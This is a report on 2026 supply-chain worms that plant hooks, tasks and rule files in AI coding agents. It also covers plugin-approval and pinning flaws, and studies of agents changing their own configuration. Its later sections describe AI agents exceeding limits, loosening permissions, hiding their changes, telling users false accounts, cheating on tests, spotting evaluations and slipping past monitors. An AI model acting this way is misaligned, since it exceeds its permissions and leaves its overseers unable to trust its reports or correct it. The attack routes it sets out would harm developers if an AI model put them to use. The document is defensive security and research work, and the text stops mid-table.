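On 3 June 2026, a variant called Miasma spread through both 57 malicious npm packages and GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes the GitHub route, in which the worm apparently used stolen tokens to write directly to repositories. Developers could be infected this way without installing a package.

One affected project was mantine-datatable, a component for showing tables on web pages. A single commit added a malicious program and five ways to start it: session hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a rule file for Cursor, a VS Code task and a changed test command in the project's npm file. The worm made the same change to five of the maintainer's repositories in 49 seconds. Elsewhere in the campaign, it used Composer and Bundler configuration files, for a total of seven kinds of file.

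SafeDep reports 121 affected repositories in one article and 123 in another. Both figures are probably too low, because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch, the one people normally see first. The victims included an official Microsoft Azure project, which the attackers reached with a token stolen from one of its contributors.

Most of these tools ask the user to trust a folder first, as SafeDep acknowledges elsewhere, so its claim that opening an affected project ran the program "with no further interaction" is too strong. But the prompt was a weak defence here because the projects were genuine, and users could honestly say they trusted the authors. A developer who had trusted the project months earlier and then downloaded the latest changes might have seen no prompt in Claude Code, which doesn't review hooks separately.

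Cleanup was slow. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that on 11 June, six days after SafeDep published its list of 123 repositories, 86 (70%) were still infected, 21 were clean, and 16 had been deleted, disabled or made private. SafeDep says nearly all the clean ones had a security team behind them, although its examples include several individual maintainers.

### Later waves

In July, Antipov (2026) reported on another worm in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*. This npm worm, SANDWORM_MODE, infected coding tools through a fake MCP server.

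In August, a Mini Shai-Hulud variant called ChainDrop infected packages from many unrelated publishers and used stolen GitHub credentials to add Claude Code and VS Code files to repositories. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages, and Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, puts their combined installs at two billion a month. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a count of more than 1,300 from the security company Aikido. Both articles appeared on 5 August, so Microsoft and Aikido probably counted differently.

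The worm reappeared on a smaller scale in September, when Aikido found an already known version in four npm releases (Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). In October, attackers compromised the npm package of Tensorlake, which provides cloud services and sandboxes. A StepSecurity researcher found that the malware again wrote Claude Code and VS Code files into any repositories it could reach (quoted in The Hacker News (2026), *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*).

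npm had turned off install scripts by default on 8 July. Yassin and Rapoport (2026), in *Shai-Hulud’s New Frontier*, present the August wave as a shift from package installation to developers' tools. The shift had begun earlier, because the May worm already used agent hooks and editor tasks. ChainDrop and the Tensorlake malware also still used install scripts, which would have worked on machines with an older npm. As more people update, though, attackers will have a stronger reason to use agent and editor files.

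Microsoft recommends npm 12 and a setting that makes npm wait before it accepts a new release. Socket detected most of the malicious versions released on 19 May within about 12 minutes, so even a one-day wait would probably have blocked them. It would not have stopped Miasma from changing repositories directly.

### What the agent files added

An install script normally runs an attacker's code once per installation. A session hook or editor task can run it again every time the developer returns to the project, even if they have removed the package. Malware that finds no useful credential the first time can search again later, when the developer may have logged in to something new.

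The files also let the worm move between people who share a repository. One developer installs a bad package, the worm commits its files with that developer's token, and a colleague who never installed the package opens the project. If the code runs on the colleague's machine, it can steal their credentials and reach more repositories. The published figures count packages and repositories, so they can't show how many infections the agent hooks caused, and nobody seems to have measured how many happened this way.

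The Shai-Hulud and Miasma attacks spread through ordinary code that searched for tokens, published packages and edited repositories without a model making any decisions. Most of the planted files also started the malware directly. The exception was Miasma's rule file for Cursor, which contained an instruction for the model to run the program and worked only if the model complied. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) treats malware in packages and self-replicating prompts as separate threats because they need different evidence and defences.

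In August 2025, malware in the Nx build system used victims' own Claude, Amazon Q and Gemini command-line tools to look for secrets to steal (SafeDep). The 2026 worms instead mostly used the agents' configuration to start running.

### Why removing the package is not enough

Uninstalling an infected package deletes the package's own folder. The hooks and tasks remain because they are elsewhere in the project or in the home folder. Any credentials the worm has already copied also keep working until somebody revokes them.

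In May, the maintainer of mantine-datatable replaced his access tokens and rebuilt both of his laptops from scratch. The worm still got into his repositories in June, using a token for GitHub's command-line tool that dated from January. SafeDep thinks the worm most likely stole that token through the TanStack packages.

The token survived because GitHub can issue many tokens under one authorization, the standing permission a user gives an application. Cancelling one token leaves the others valid, and only cancelling the authorization ends them all. The attackers could therefore still have access to his account even if his new laptops were clean.

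Cancelling a stolen token too soon can also do damage. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, a software company's account of its own response, describes a background program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If it didn't, the program deleted the developer's home folder. ChainDrop tried to install a similar trap only under certain conditions (Microsoft), so not every infected machine has one. But in October the Tensorlake malware included a Windows version of the trap, and responders should assume it may be present.

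The security company Hive Pro advises finding and removing this program before replacing any GitHub tokens. VentureBeat, citing the security company Wiz, says to isolate the machine before cancelling the tokens. Isolation seems the better first step, because it doesn't depend on recognising a program whose name and location may change in the next attack. Switching the machine off is the most cautious way to isolate it, but investigators lose anything held only in memory.

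A sensible order is therefore:

1. Isolate the affected machine, and don't open the suspect project in an editor or agent or run its tests.
2. From a clean machine, cancel the GitHub and npm credentials first, since the worm uses these to spread. On GitHub, cancel the whole authorization for any affected application.
3. Cancel everything else the machine could reach, including cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and the keys in agent and MCP settings.
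4. Check what the attackers did with the credentials while they still worked, and warn anyone who shares the affected repositories or uses the packages.
5. Rebuild the machine, and only then put new credentials on it.

The first step should take minutes, because the attackers can keep using the credentials until the second is complete.

The third step is long because by September the worm was searching 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). The May version also tried to read password managers through their command-line programs (SafeDep), so a developer who used one may have to change the passwords stored there too. It's safer to replace every credential on the machine than to guess which ones the worm found.

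The table lists what to inspect or rebuild beyond the infected package.

| What to check | Why | What to do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User-level agent and editor settings | A hook here can run in every project | Start with fresh settings, and read old ones before restoring them |
| Other projects on the machine | The May worm copied itself into other local JavaScript projects | Replace them with fresh clones of clean versions |
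| Every branch of each repository | Miasma wrote to side branches too | Search each branch for the malicious program and return it to the last clean commit |
| Automated workflows | The May worm added one that collected secrets | Remove unfamiliar workflows and replace the secrets they could read |
| Published packages | A stolen token can publish new versions | Look for releases that no maintainer made, and withdraw them |
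| Package caches and shared machine images | They may hold infected copies | Clear the caches and rebuild the images |
| Software built during the infection | The build may have included malicious code | Build it again from clean sources |

Many developers back up their personal settings so they can set up a new computer quickly. Restoring that backup could put the worm's hook on the rebuilt machine.

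Side branches are easy to miss. The maintainers of MeterSphere's installation files removed Miasma from their default branch on 8 June, but SafeDep still found it on three other branches three days later. Searching for suspicious authors doesn't help much, because all but three of the 808 malicious commits SafeDep catalogued carried the real maintainer's name. SafeDep recommends resetting the branch to the commit before the malicious one and asking GitHub to delete the leftover data, rather than just reversing the commit, which leaves the program in the repository's history.

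A valid signature doesn't prove that a package is clean. Some ChainDrop releases could carry genuine records of where they were built, because the worm published them through the project's own automated workflow (Microsoft). A team choosing a version to return to should also compare it with the source code and release history.

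## What happens when an approved hook or plugin changes?

As the Miasma attacks showed, a developer approves a project once, but the harness relies on that approval in every later session, even if other people have since changed the project. Plugins, which are packages that can add hooks, skills and MCP servers to an agent, have the same problem. Developers usually install them from an online catalogue called a marketplace.

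A harness can detect a change only in what it recorded when the user approved the hook or plugin. It might have recorded a name, a version, the exact text of a definition, or the contents of every file the definition refers to.

### One formatting hook, approved four ways

GitHub's Copilot documentation gives a harmless example of a hook that runs after the agent uses a tool. The hook's definition names a script, stored in a separate folder, which formats the changed files. Suppose a team packages a similar hook as version 1.2.0 of a plugin called `tidy`, and a developer approves it.

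If the harness records only the name, it will accept anything that later appears under the name `tidy`. If it also records the version, it will request approval again when the team releases 1.3.0. But the publisher could change the files without changing the version number.

The harness could instead record a hash of the hook's definition, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The hash covers the event that triggers the hook and the command it runs, but not the contents of the script that the command calls. To cover those, the harness also has to record the contents of the script and any other files the script loads.

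The table shows which changes would make the harness ask again.

| Change | Name | Version number | Definition text | Contents of every file |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A new release adds a hook that runs at session start | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hook runs after a different event, under the old version number | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The script gets a new line, under the old version number | No | No | No | Yes |
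| A new release only corrects a spelling mistake in the manual | No | Yes | No | No |
| The developer updates Prettier, which the script starts | No | No | No | Only if the record includes Prettier's files |

The last column looks best but is hard to achieve. Prettier is a separate program with its own files and settings. Asking about every change to them would worsen prompt fatigue, so any practical scheme has to stop following references somewhere.

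A Git commit hash is a useful compromise. Git calculates it from the commit's contents, so it identifies a version and also fixes every file in the plugin's repository, including the script. It doesn't cover Prettier, which comes from elsewhere. A branch name gives much weaker protection. Red Hat (2026) warns that if a workflow refers to a shared GitHub Action by its main branch, each run executes whatever is on that branch at the time.

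### Cursor's approve-once flaw

The flaw CVE-2025-54136 let somebody change an MCP entry in Cursor after a colleague had approved it. Cursor in effect attached the approval to the server's name, so it accepted later changes to the command behind that name without asking again.

Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, which prompts the user for approval again when the entry changes. The approval now covers the entry's definition, but if the entry starts a script, somebody could presumably still change the script without triggering a new prompt.

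### Codex and the exact definition

Codex applies the stricter rule to hooks, using the stored hashes mentioned earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. The `/hooks` command lists the hooks that still need review. The rule also covers hooks inside plugins, so installing `tidy` in Codex would not be enough to make its hook run.

OpenAI added these protections over several releases. Datadog Security Labs reports that version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks, 0.129.0 added the hashes, and 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

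Codex makes two exceptions. It treats an administrator's managed hooks as already trusted, and it has an option for automated runs that skips the review. A pipeline that uses this option needs some other check on its hooks.

Datadog noted in August 2026 that a gap remains because changing the script a hook runs doesn't trigger a new review. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026), a third-party article from three weeks later, reports that it does. The article cites another company's blog for this, while OpenAI's description mentions only the hook's definition, so Datadog's account is probably safer to rely on. A team can check its own version by approving a harmless hook, adding a comment to the script and seeing whether Codex requests another review.

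Managed hooks have a similar gap. An organization can set their definitions centrally, but OpenAI leaves the organization to install and update the scripts they run. Anyone who can write to the folder that holds those scripts could change them, so ordinary users should not have write access. On Linux and macOS, GitHub Copilot checks that the administrator account owns the files that define an organization's policy hooks and that other users don't have permission to change them.

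### Updates that add hooks

*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when an update adds or changes a hook in an installed plugin. In its Claude Code example, an update added three hooks to a plugin the user had already approved, and Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for approval.

The researchers used their test framework, HookPry, to run 40 test cases on each of 25 combinations of harness and model, for 1,000 runs in total. The runs used temporary environments and invented data. A run counted as a success only if a separate check confirmed the whole intended effect, such as collecting a planted credential or altering a source file. 770 runs (77.0%) succeeded and another 34 partly succeeded. No harness explicitly blocked any of them.

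| Harness | All cases | Cases that tried to make a further lasting change |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hermes | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 100% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 6.2% |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.2% |

In about 18% of all runs the hook never fired, perhaps often because its trigger event did not occur. Li and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the environment and to restrictions applied after the hook started, such as limits on network or file access. The lower rates therefore do not mean that Claude Code or Codex detected an unapproved hook. The low figures in the last column are also less reassuring than they look, because a hook in an installed plugin already persists.

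The Codex result is puzzling because OpenAI's documentation, which predates the study, describes a review that should have blocked every new hook until the user approved it. Li and colleagues do not explain how their runs got past this review. They may have used an older version, used the option that skips the review, or approved the hooks in advance. The 65.0% rate therefore may not apply to Codex users who have the review turned on.

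The 77.0% rate assumes that the victim has installed the plugin and received the update. The study did not measure how often either happens, so the rate is not the chance that a plugin will harm its user. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of cases. In a separate set of 50 tasks on Claude Code, with a model outside the main tests, hooks succeeded 46 times (92%), compared with 52.5% in the table.

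That second set of tasks also gives a rough measure of how much the model's judgement protects the user. Some hooks acted directly, while others only gave the model a misleading text and left it to act. The hooks that relied on the model succeeded 28 times out of 50. In 12 of the 22 failures the hook never started, so the model's choices can explain at most 10.

Scanning the plugin's files did not reliably find the problem either. The researchers gave three tools 40 malicious samples and 40 harmless ones:

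- Microsoft Defender, an antivirus program, found none of the malicious samples.
- Semgrep, a code scanner, found 19 with five general rules.
- A set of eight rules that the researchers wrote specifically for hooks found 20.

Together, the three tools found 21 samples and missed 19 (47.5%), so the two sets of rules caught almost the same samples. None of the tools raised a false alarm, but the harmless samples were artificial and low-risk. The researchers also configured Semgrep themselves and did not test any commercial products designed for agents. Those products might do better or worse.

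Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses require separate approval for each changed hook. In their analysis, the attack's success rate falls to zero if a new hook cannot inherit the plugin's approval. This is true almost by definition, since a hook that does not load cannot do anything, but it does identify inherited approval as the decision that failed. The approval prompt would be easiest to answer if it showed only what had changed since the last approval. When the researchers published, they had told all the affected vendors and were waiting for replies.

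### Plugin4Shell

A marketplace can also pin a plugin to one commit. Somebody reviews the code at that commit, and the marketplace entry then gives the commit's hash, so every user should get exactly the reviewed files. In the `tidy` example, pinning would cover the script as well as the definition.

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes how pinning a plugin to a specific commit failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but did not verify that the code they installed matched it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make an agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in force.

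Even if the review were careful and the marketplace entry correct, the user would still get the wrong code. AIR therefore argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent turns the pin into files on disk. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

Only an attacker who controls the repository can use the flaw. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. AIR writes that earlier takeovers of the repositories behind skills affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents. AIR sells its own marketplace for agent add-ons, so it benefits if companies distrust the open ones, but the stolen tokens in the Miasma attacks show that outsiders do gain this kind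 of control.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click". The user must have installed the plugin at some point, but may not have to do anything after that. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already on the machine.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared its report with the vendors' own pages on 27 September and found this:

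| Agent | First fixed version | Public record |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 (16 June) | Release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a check of plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No matching changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product |

Google moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June and confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI. Anyone who still uses plugins in Gemini CLI should plan to leave it.

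A company could easily miss this flaw. The Hacker News found that, as of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Tools that check installed software against CVE lists would not have flagged it, so administrators have to compare version numbers themselves.

Updating the agent may also leave a bad plugin in place. The new check presumably runs when the agent fetches a plugin, so a copy installed by an older version of the agent could stay on disk until the next fetch. Reinstalling the plugins after the update is safer. If a plugin was replaced, the machine needs the same cleanup as after a worm, including new credentials.

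Where there is no fix, Digital Matters advises companies to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to. Trent suggests turning off automatic updates when the agent does not fully verify what it installs. That also delays security fixes, so someone has to review and install updates regularly.

The fixes for Plugin4Shell ensure that the agent installs the commit pinned in the marketplace entry, but they do not solve the problem that HookPry tested. If the marketplace moves the pin to a newer commit with an extra hook, the check still passes, and whether the user is told about the hook depends on the harness. A team that wants to guard against both problems needs an agent that verifies the pin and a person who reviews the hooks before the pin moves.

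### When the code is on someone else's server

Some plugins contain only the address of a remote MCP server. The server's owner can change what the server does while the definition stays the same and every file on the developer's machine still matches its recorded hash. Red Hat points out that such a change needs no commit and goes through no review, so pinning the plugin does not help.

A harness could record the descriptions of a server's tools and ask for approval again when they change. This would catch a new tool or a reworded description, but not different behaviour behind the same description. Approving a remote server means trusting whoever runs it for as long as the connection lasts. The developer has some protection because the server's code does not run on their machine, but the agent still reads the server's responses and may act on them.

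## Do agents change their own configuration, and do they conceal it?

An agent can change its own settings even when no publisher, worm or planted text has led it to. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a file in a folder where it isn't allowed to write. The agent may find it quickest to add that folder to its own list of writable locations. If nobody has ruled this out, the agent is complying with the request. If it knows of a rule against the change, it is violating a restriction, and it may also conceal what it did.

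The best evidence on compliance comes from a controlled experiment, while the best evidence on violation and concealment comes mostly from AI developers' reports on their own models.

### Widening a limit to do what the user asked

The file example really happened in Dispach, a program for running agents. Dispach gives each agent a tool that edits the agent's own configuration and saves the changes without asking the user. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) tested how often models use this tool to loosen their own restrictions.

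The researchers protected six settings, which control:

- the folders the agent may write to
- who may send it messages
- the network address where it accepts connections
- where it finds the token that callers must present
- the commands it may not run
- whether it may make changes after reading untrusted material

The test uses eighteen requests. Six describe a goal that the agent can reach most easily by changing a protected setting, without naming the setting. Another six ask for such a change explicitly. The last six ask for legitimate changes that should succeed, to check that the agent can still do ordinary work.

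The main model was GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning mode off. The twelve requests that involved protected settings ran six times each, for 72 cases. With no protection in place, the model saved a wider limit in 25 of them (35%).

In one request, the agent's owner asked to use it from a laptop on the same wifi network and said the agent could change its own settings. The agent initially accepted connections only from its own machine. In five of six runs, the model changed the agent's network address so that other machines could reach it after the next restart. The owner had not mentioned the address, but the change is hard to call misbehaviour because the laptop could not have connected without it. The owner may not have realised that it also opened the agent to other devices on the network.

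The 35% figure combines two kinds of request. In 17 of the 25 cases, the user had named the change. The other eight came from the 36 cases in which the user only described a goal, and most of those eight came from the wifi request. The incident that prompted the study did not recur in 24 further runs of the file request.

Every request also included permission for the agent to change its settings. In preliminary runs without that permission, the model changed nothing, because the tool's description included an instruction not to configure things on its own initiative. Hossain and Mahmud therefore describe the changes as compliance rather than initiative, which seems right.

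Other models behaved similarly in smaller tests. With no protection, Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved a protected value in 8 of 11 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5 of 11. Each request ran only once, so these figures aren't enough to rank the models.

### Why written rules stopped only some requests

The researchers then added rules to the agent's instructions. One version listed the six protected fields by name. Another described the forbidden effects, such as letting other machines reach the agent, without naming the fields. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna saved a protected value.

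| Protection | User described a goal | User named the change |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Rule naming the fields | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Rule naming the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both rules | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

Each rule worked only on requests that used the rule's own words. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares the rule with the request rather than with the effect of its next action. If the user names a field that the rule forbids changing, the match is obvious. A request to connect from a laptop contains no forbidden name, so the model starts looking for a setting that will make the connection work.

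More surprisingly, the model then saves the change, even though it has to give the tool a field name that is on the list of forbidden names. When the rule instead describes effects and the user names a field, the model has to work out what changing that field would do, and it apparently doesn't. A model that reasons before acting might make these connections more often, but the study didn't test one.

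Using both rules together helped but did not close the gap. Developers who test such a rule only with requests that share its wording will probably overestimate how well it works.

The model broke a rule when it saved a forbidden value, but that doesn't show that it recognised the violation. In one run with both rules, it turned off a protection and then told the user that it could not do so. The false reply kept the user from learning of the change, but a single case can't show whether the model was deceiving the user or confused.

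### A check when the agent saves the change

The researchers also tested a check inside the configuration tool that refuses protected changes regardless of the agent's instructions. With the check in place, the two main models, GPT-5.6 Luna and a small Llama model, attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases. The tool saved none of these changes.

Given how the check works, it is unsurprising that no changes were saved. The 65 attempts matter more, because saved changes alone would not distinguish an agent that never tried from one that the check blocked every time.

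In the wifi example, the agent turned on its network interface and told the owner it was not allowed to change the address. The check also blocks the owner's requests, because the tool can't distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's. An owner who wants a wider limit has to edit the file by hand. Legitimate changes succeeded in 22 of 35 cases, about as often as before (21 of 36).

The researchers also wrote requests meant to get around the check, including some in which the user rejected the agent's refusal and demanded the same result. The model attempted a protected change in 33 of 98 such cases, again without success. But the check covers only one tool, and an agent that can run shell commands can edit the configuration file directly. Hossain and Mahmud therefore warn that anyone relying on the check must not give the agent a shell. Most coding agents need one, so their harnesses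 would have to protect the file another way.

The experiment used only six wordings of each type of request, and repeated runs of the same request tended to turn out alike, so the researchers put the effective sample per type closer to six than to 36. They were also testing their own software, which had a fault during all the runs. Once the model had taken its first action in a turn, its history showed the user's request after that action instead of before it. The researchers have since fixed the fault and say that some counts may change when they repeat the tests.

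### Getting around a known restriction

Evidence that models knowingly break restrictions comes mainly from system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners in April.

Anthropic found these behaviours by having another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read records of its staff's sessions afterwards:

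- **Getting around restrictions.** Earlier versions tried this in less than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs), and the final version still did so, though less often.
- **Loosening another agent's permissions.** Earlier versions started helper agents with fewer restrictions than the user probably intended, also in less than 0.01% of completions, and Anthropic saw less of this in the final version.

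Agents most often tried to get around a restriction when they lacked access they needed for their task, or when a fault stopped them from working. These attempts often failed, and the agents did not try to be subtle. Badly chosen limits in a harness may therefore provoke some of the behaviour they are meant to prevent.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught Mythos Preview attempting to cheat in 7.8% of runs of its cybersecurity tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The institute counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action as an attempt to cheat. Hard security tests give a model far more reason to look for a forbidden shortcut than most office work does, so these rates would be very different in another setting.

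### Hiding the change

Concealment was much rarer in Anthropic's records. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, all from earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one case, the model used a configuration file to get around a limit on which files it could edit, then removed the traces. Anthropic reports no clear cover-up by the final version.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The model had also given an innocent reason for the cleanup in a comment, which said it would keep later file comparisons tidy. Anthropic accepts that this is technically plausible.

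The model's internal activity suggests otherwise. Patterns of activity that researchers associate with concealment and strategic manipulation, called features, were active while the model planned and carried out the cleanup. A second method, which translates internal activity into ordinary language, produced a description of the cleanup as a way to avoid detection.

This evidence is useful but indirect, because researchers infer what a feature represents from the examples that activate it, and the translations can be wrong. A feature can also be active because the model recognises an action as bad, not because it intends to take it. When Anthropic artificially strengthened features linked to forbidden actions, the model often became less likely to take those actions and sometimes refused.

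In another case, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. It used the answer and wrote in its reasoning that the margin of error should not look implausibly small. No worrying features were active during the search that exposed the answer, but features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared. This timing makes the internal evidence more convincing, because it shows that the features were not active throughout the session.

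Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an outside account of these cases, says the model knew it was breaking the rules and then lied about it. That description fits the hidden answer case better than the configuration file case, where the argument for deception depends more on interpreting the model's internal activity.

Anthropic's benign explanation of what the model was trying to achieve is mostly compatible with the internal evidence about whether it recognised that its method was forbidden. The model could have been trying to help the user while knowing that it was breaking a rule. A hidden change is no easier for someone auditing the machine to find if the model meant to help.

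The Security Institute also found that models often failed to admit cheating when it questioned them afterwards. This may not be concealment, because the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time and might not have recognised it as cheating. Asking an agent whether it changed its settings is therefore a poor substitute for checking the files.

### Later system cards

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI similarly attributes most of the misbehaviour it sees in coding agents to a mixture of eagerness to finish the task and an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, although OpenAI describes the rate as low.

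OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has examples closer to configuration. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks up to the last step and had the new model continue in a simulated environment. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 cases (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

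In one flagged case, Astra changed a safeguard that restricted which code could be deployed to production, because the user wanted an emergency release from an unreviewed branch. In another, it set up a recurring agent with far broader permissions than the job required and turned off approval for individual actions. Both changes served the user's request, and the second would have applied every time the agent ran. OpenAI classed none of Astra's actions as part of a broader harmful plan.

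A separate test began just after the model had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual protections. Still, the gap between 0.063% and 19% shows how much a rate depends on whether the agent meets an obstacle and how serious a case must be to count.

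Astra may also have scored better than Sol partly because the monitor judges a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra also wrote about possibly being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the exclusion would miss tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

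Apollo Research, which ran its own tests of Astra, was more sceptical. Transformer quotes Apollo as saying that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

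### What the monitors could miss

All these rates count only detected cases, and the monitoring could miss others. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the Mythos Preview card, reports that the monitoring covered most agent use inside the company, but not training or most evaluations. When Anthropic ran its monitor on seven transcripts already known to contain reckless behaviour or a security risk, an early version flagged six and the current version flagged five.

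If the monitor always caught five cases in seven, the true rate would be only 1.4 times the reported one, still tiny. But there is no reason to expect it to catch as many when an agent is trying to hide. An outside tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the tester's best strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without being told about them. Even so, the reported rate of fewer than one in a million is much better evidence about clumsy cover-ups than about skilful ones.

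Searches of old records can fail for simpler reasons. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had reached outside systems without authorization, and disclosed three in July. It had overlooked a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and found a fourth case when it searched those in August.

Anthropic has also become less confident about its models in general. In April, it rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low. It later raised that rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents, and kept it there in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

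In another exercise in the April risk update, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put faults into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The company's pre-release audit missed this behaviour, although its monitoring of everyday use could recognise it when it occurred. An audit that starts each test with a clean environment could easily miss behaviour that depends on a file left by earlier sessions.

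## What can an audit of configuration find, and what does it miss?

An agent's account of its changes is unreliable, so anyone who wants to know what can start code on a developer's machine has to examine the configuration files and compare them with the programs that actually run.

### An audit in five steps

Suppose a team uses Claude Code on a small project. The project's settings declare one hook, which runs a formatting script after each edit, and its MCP file declares one server, which queries a test database. An audit might go like this:

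1. The auditor lists every entry that can start code, both in the project and outside it, for example in the user's own settings, Git's configuration and installed plugins. The list shows what could run, as long as the auditor knew all the places to look.
2. The auditor follows each entry to the code behind it. Here that means the formatting script, the formatter it calls, and the exact version of the server package. This shows what would run today on this machine.
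3. The auditor compares the entries and the code with a baseline, which is a record of what somebody approved earlier. A match shows that nothing has changed since the approval, but the approved version may itself have been unsafe.
4. Somebody looks into every difference, including who made it and why. Only this step can separate a colleague's new hook from an attacker's, and it depends on the reviewer's judgement.
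5. The auditor starts a session in a disposable environment and matches the processes that start against the list. A process with no entry means that the list was incomplete or that something else is running. An entry with no process may only mean that its event hasn't occurred yet.

Claude Code's `/hooks` command helps with the first step by opening a read-only browser that shows each hook's event, source file and command (Anthropic). The auditor has to look elsewhere for MCP servers, helper commands and environment settings. This is usually a small job, since the median setup that Kapner and colleagues surveyed had six components, although the largest had 500.

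The finished list may be sensitive. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* warns that attackers collect these files partly for the credentials in them, so an auditor should remove any secrets before storing a baseline where other people can read it.

Following references produces false alarms. Kapner and colleagues' scanner flagged 33.1% of setups for referring to files it couldn't find. In an automated classification of 112 of these alerts, 49 were dead paths and 21 were wrong paths to real files. The other 42 pointed to files that the agent was supposed to create later. A dead path in a hook still deserves attention, because whoever later puts a file there decides what the hook runs.

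Showing that several files are dangerous in combination is even harder. An experimental check for components that read a credential and pass it to the network flagged six repositories, but all six were false positives. In one, the scanner misclassified code that counts tokens (units of text) as code that reads a credential. The other five used a key with the service that had issued it.

A baseline should also record the harness version, because the same entry can have different effects in different versions. This happened with project settings meant to put Claude Code in its mode without permission prompts. The scanner's exact version matters too, and a version number may not be enough to identify it. All of Kapner and colleagues' scan results are labeled version 7.15.0, but 310 of them came from a different commit than the rest.

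### What the Red Hat scan found

*Scanning the Harness*, a September 2026 study by four researchers at Red Hat, applied the file-reading part of such an audit to 3,171 public GitHub repositories. The researchers looked for candidates through GitHub topic labels, README files that mention configuration file names, thirty public lists and plugin marketplaces. This gave 9,295 repositories, which they reduced as follows:

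- 3,065 had no agent component.
- 1,633 had only instruction files.
- 1,322 had a single kind of component and fewer than five skills.
- 104 dropped out in later cleaning, mostly as duplicates.

The rest were 2,660 setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, and 511 collections made up almost entirely of skills. Neither group includes projects with only an AGENTS.md file. Those projects have no server package to flag, so including them would probably have lowered the rates.

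The table gives the study's main security findings for the setups.

| Finding | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
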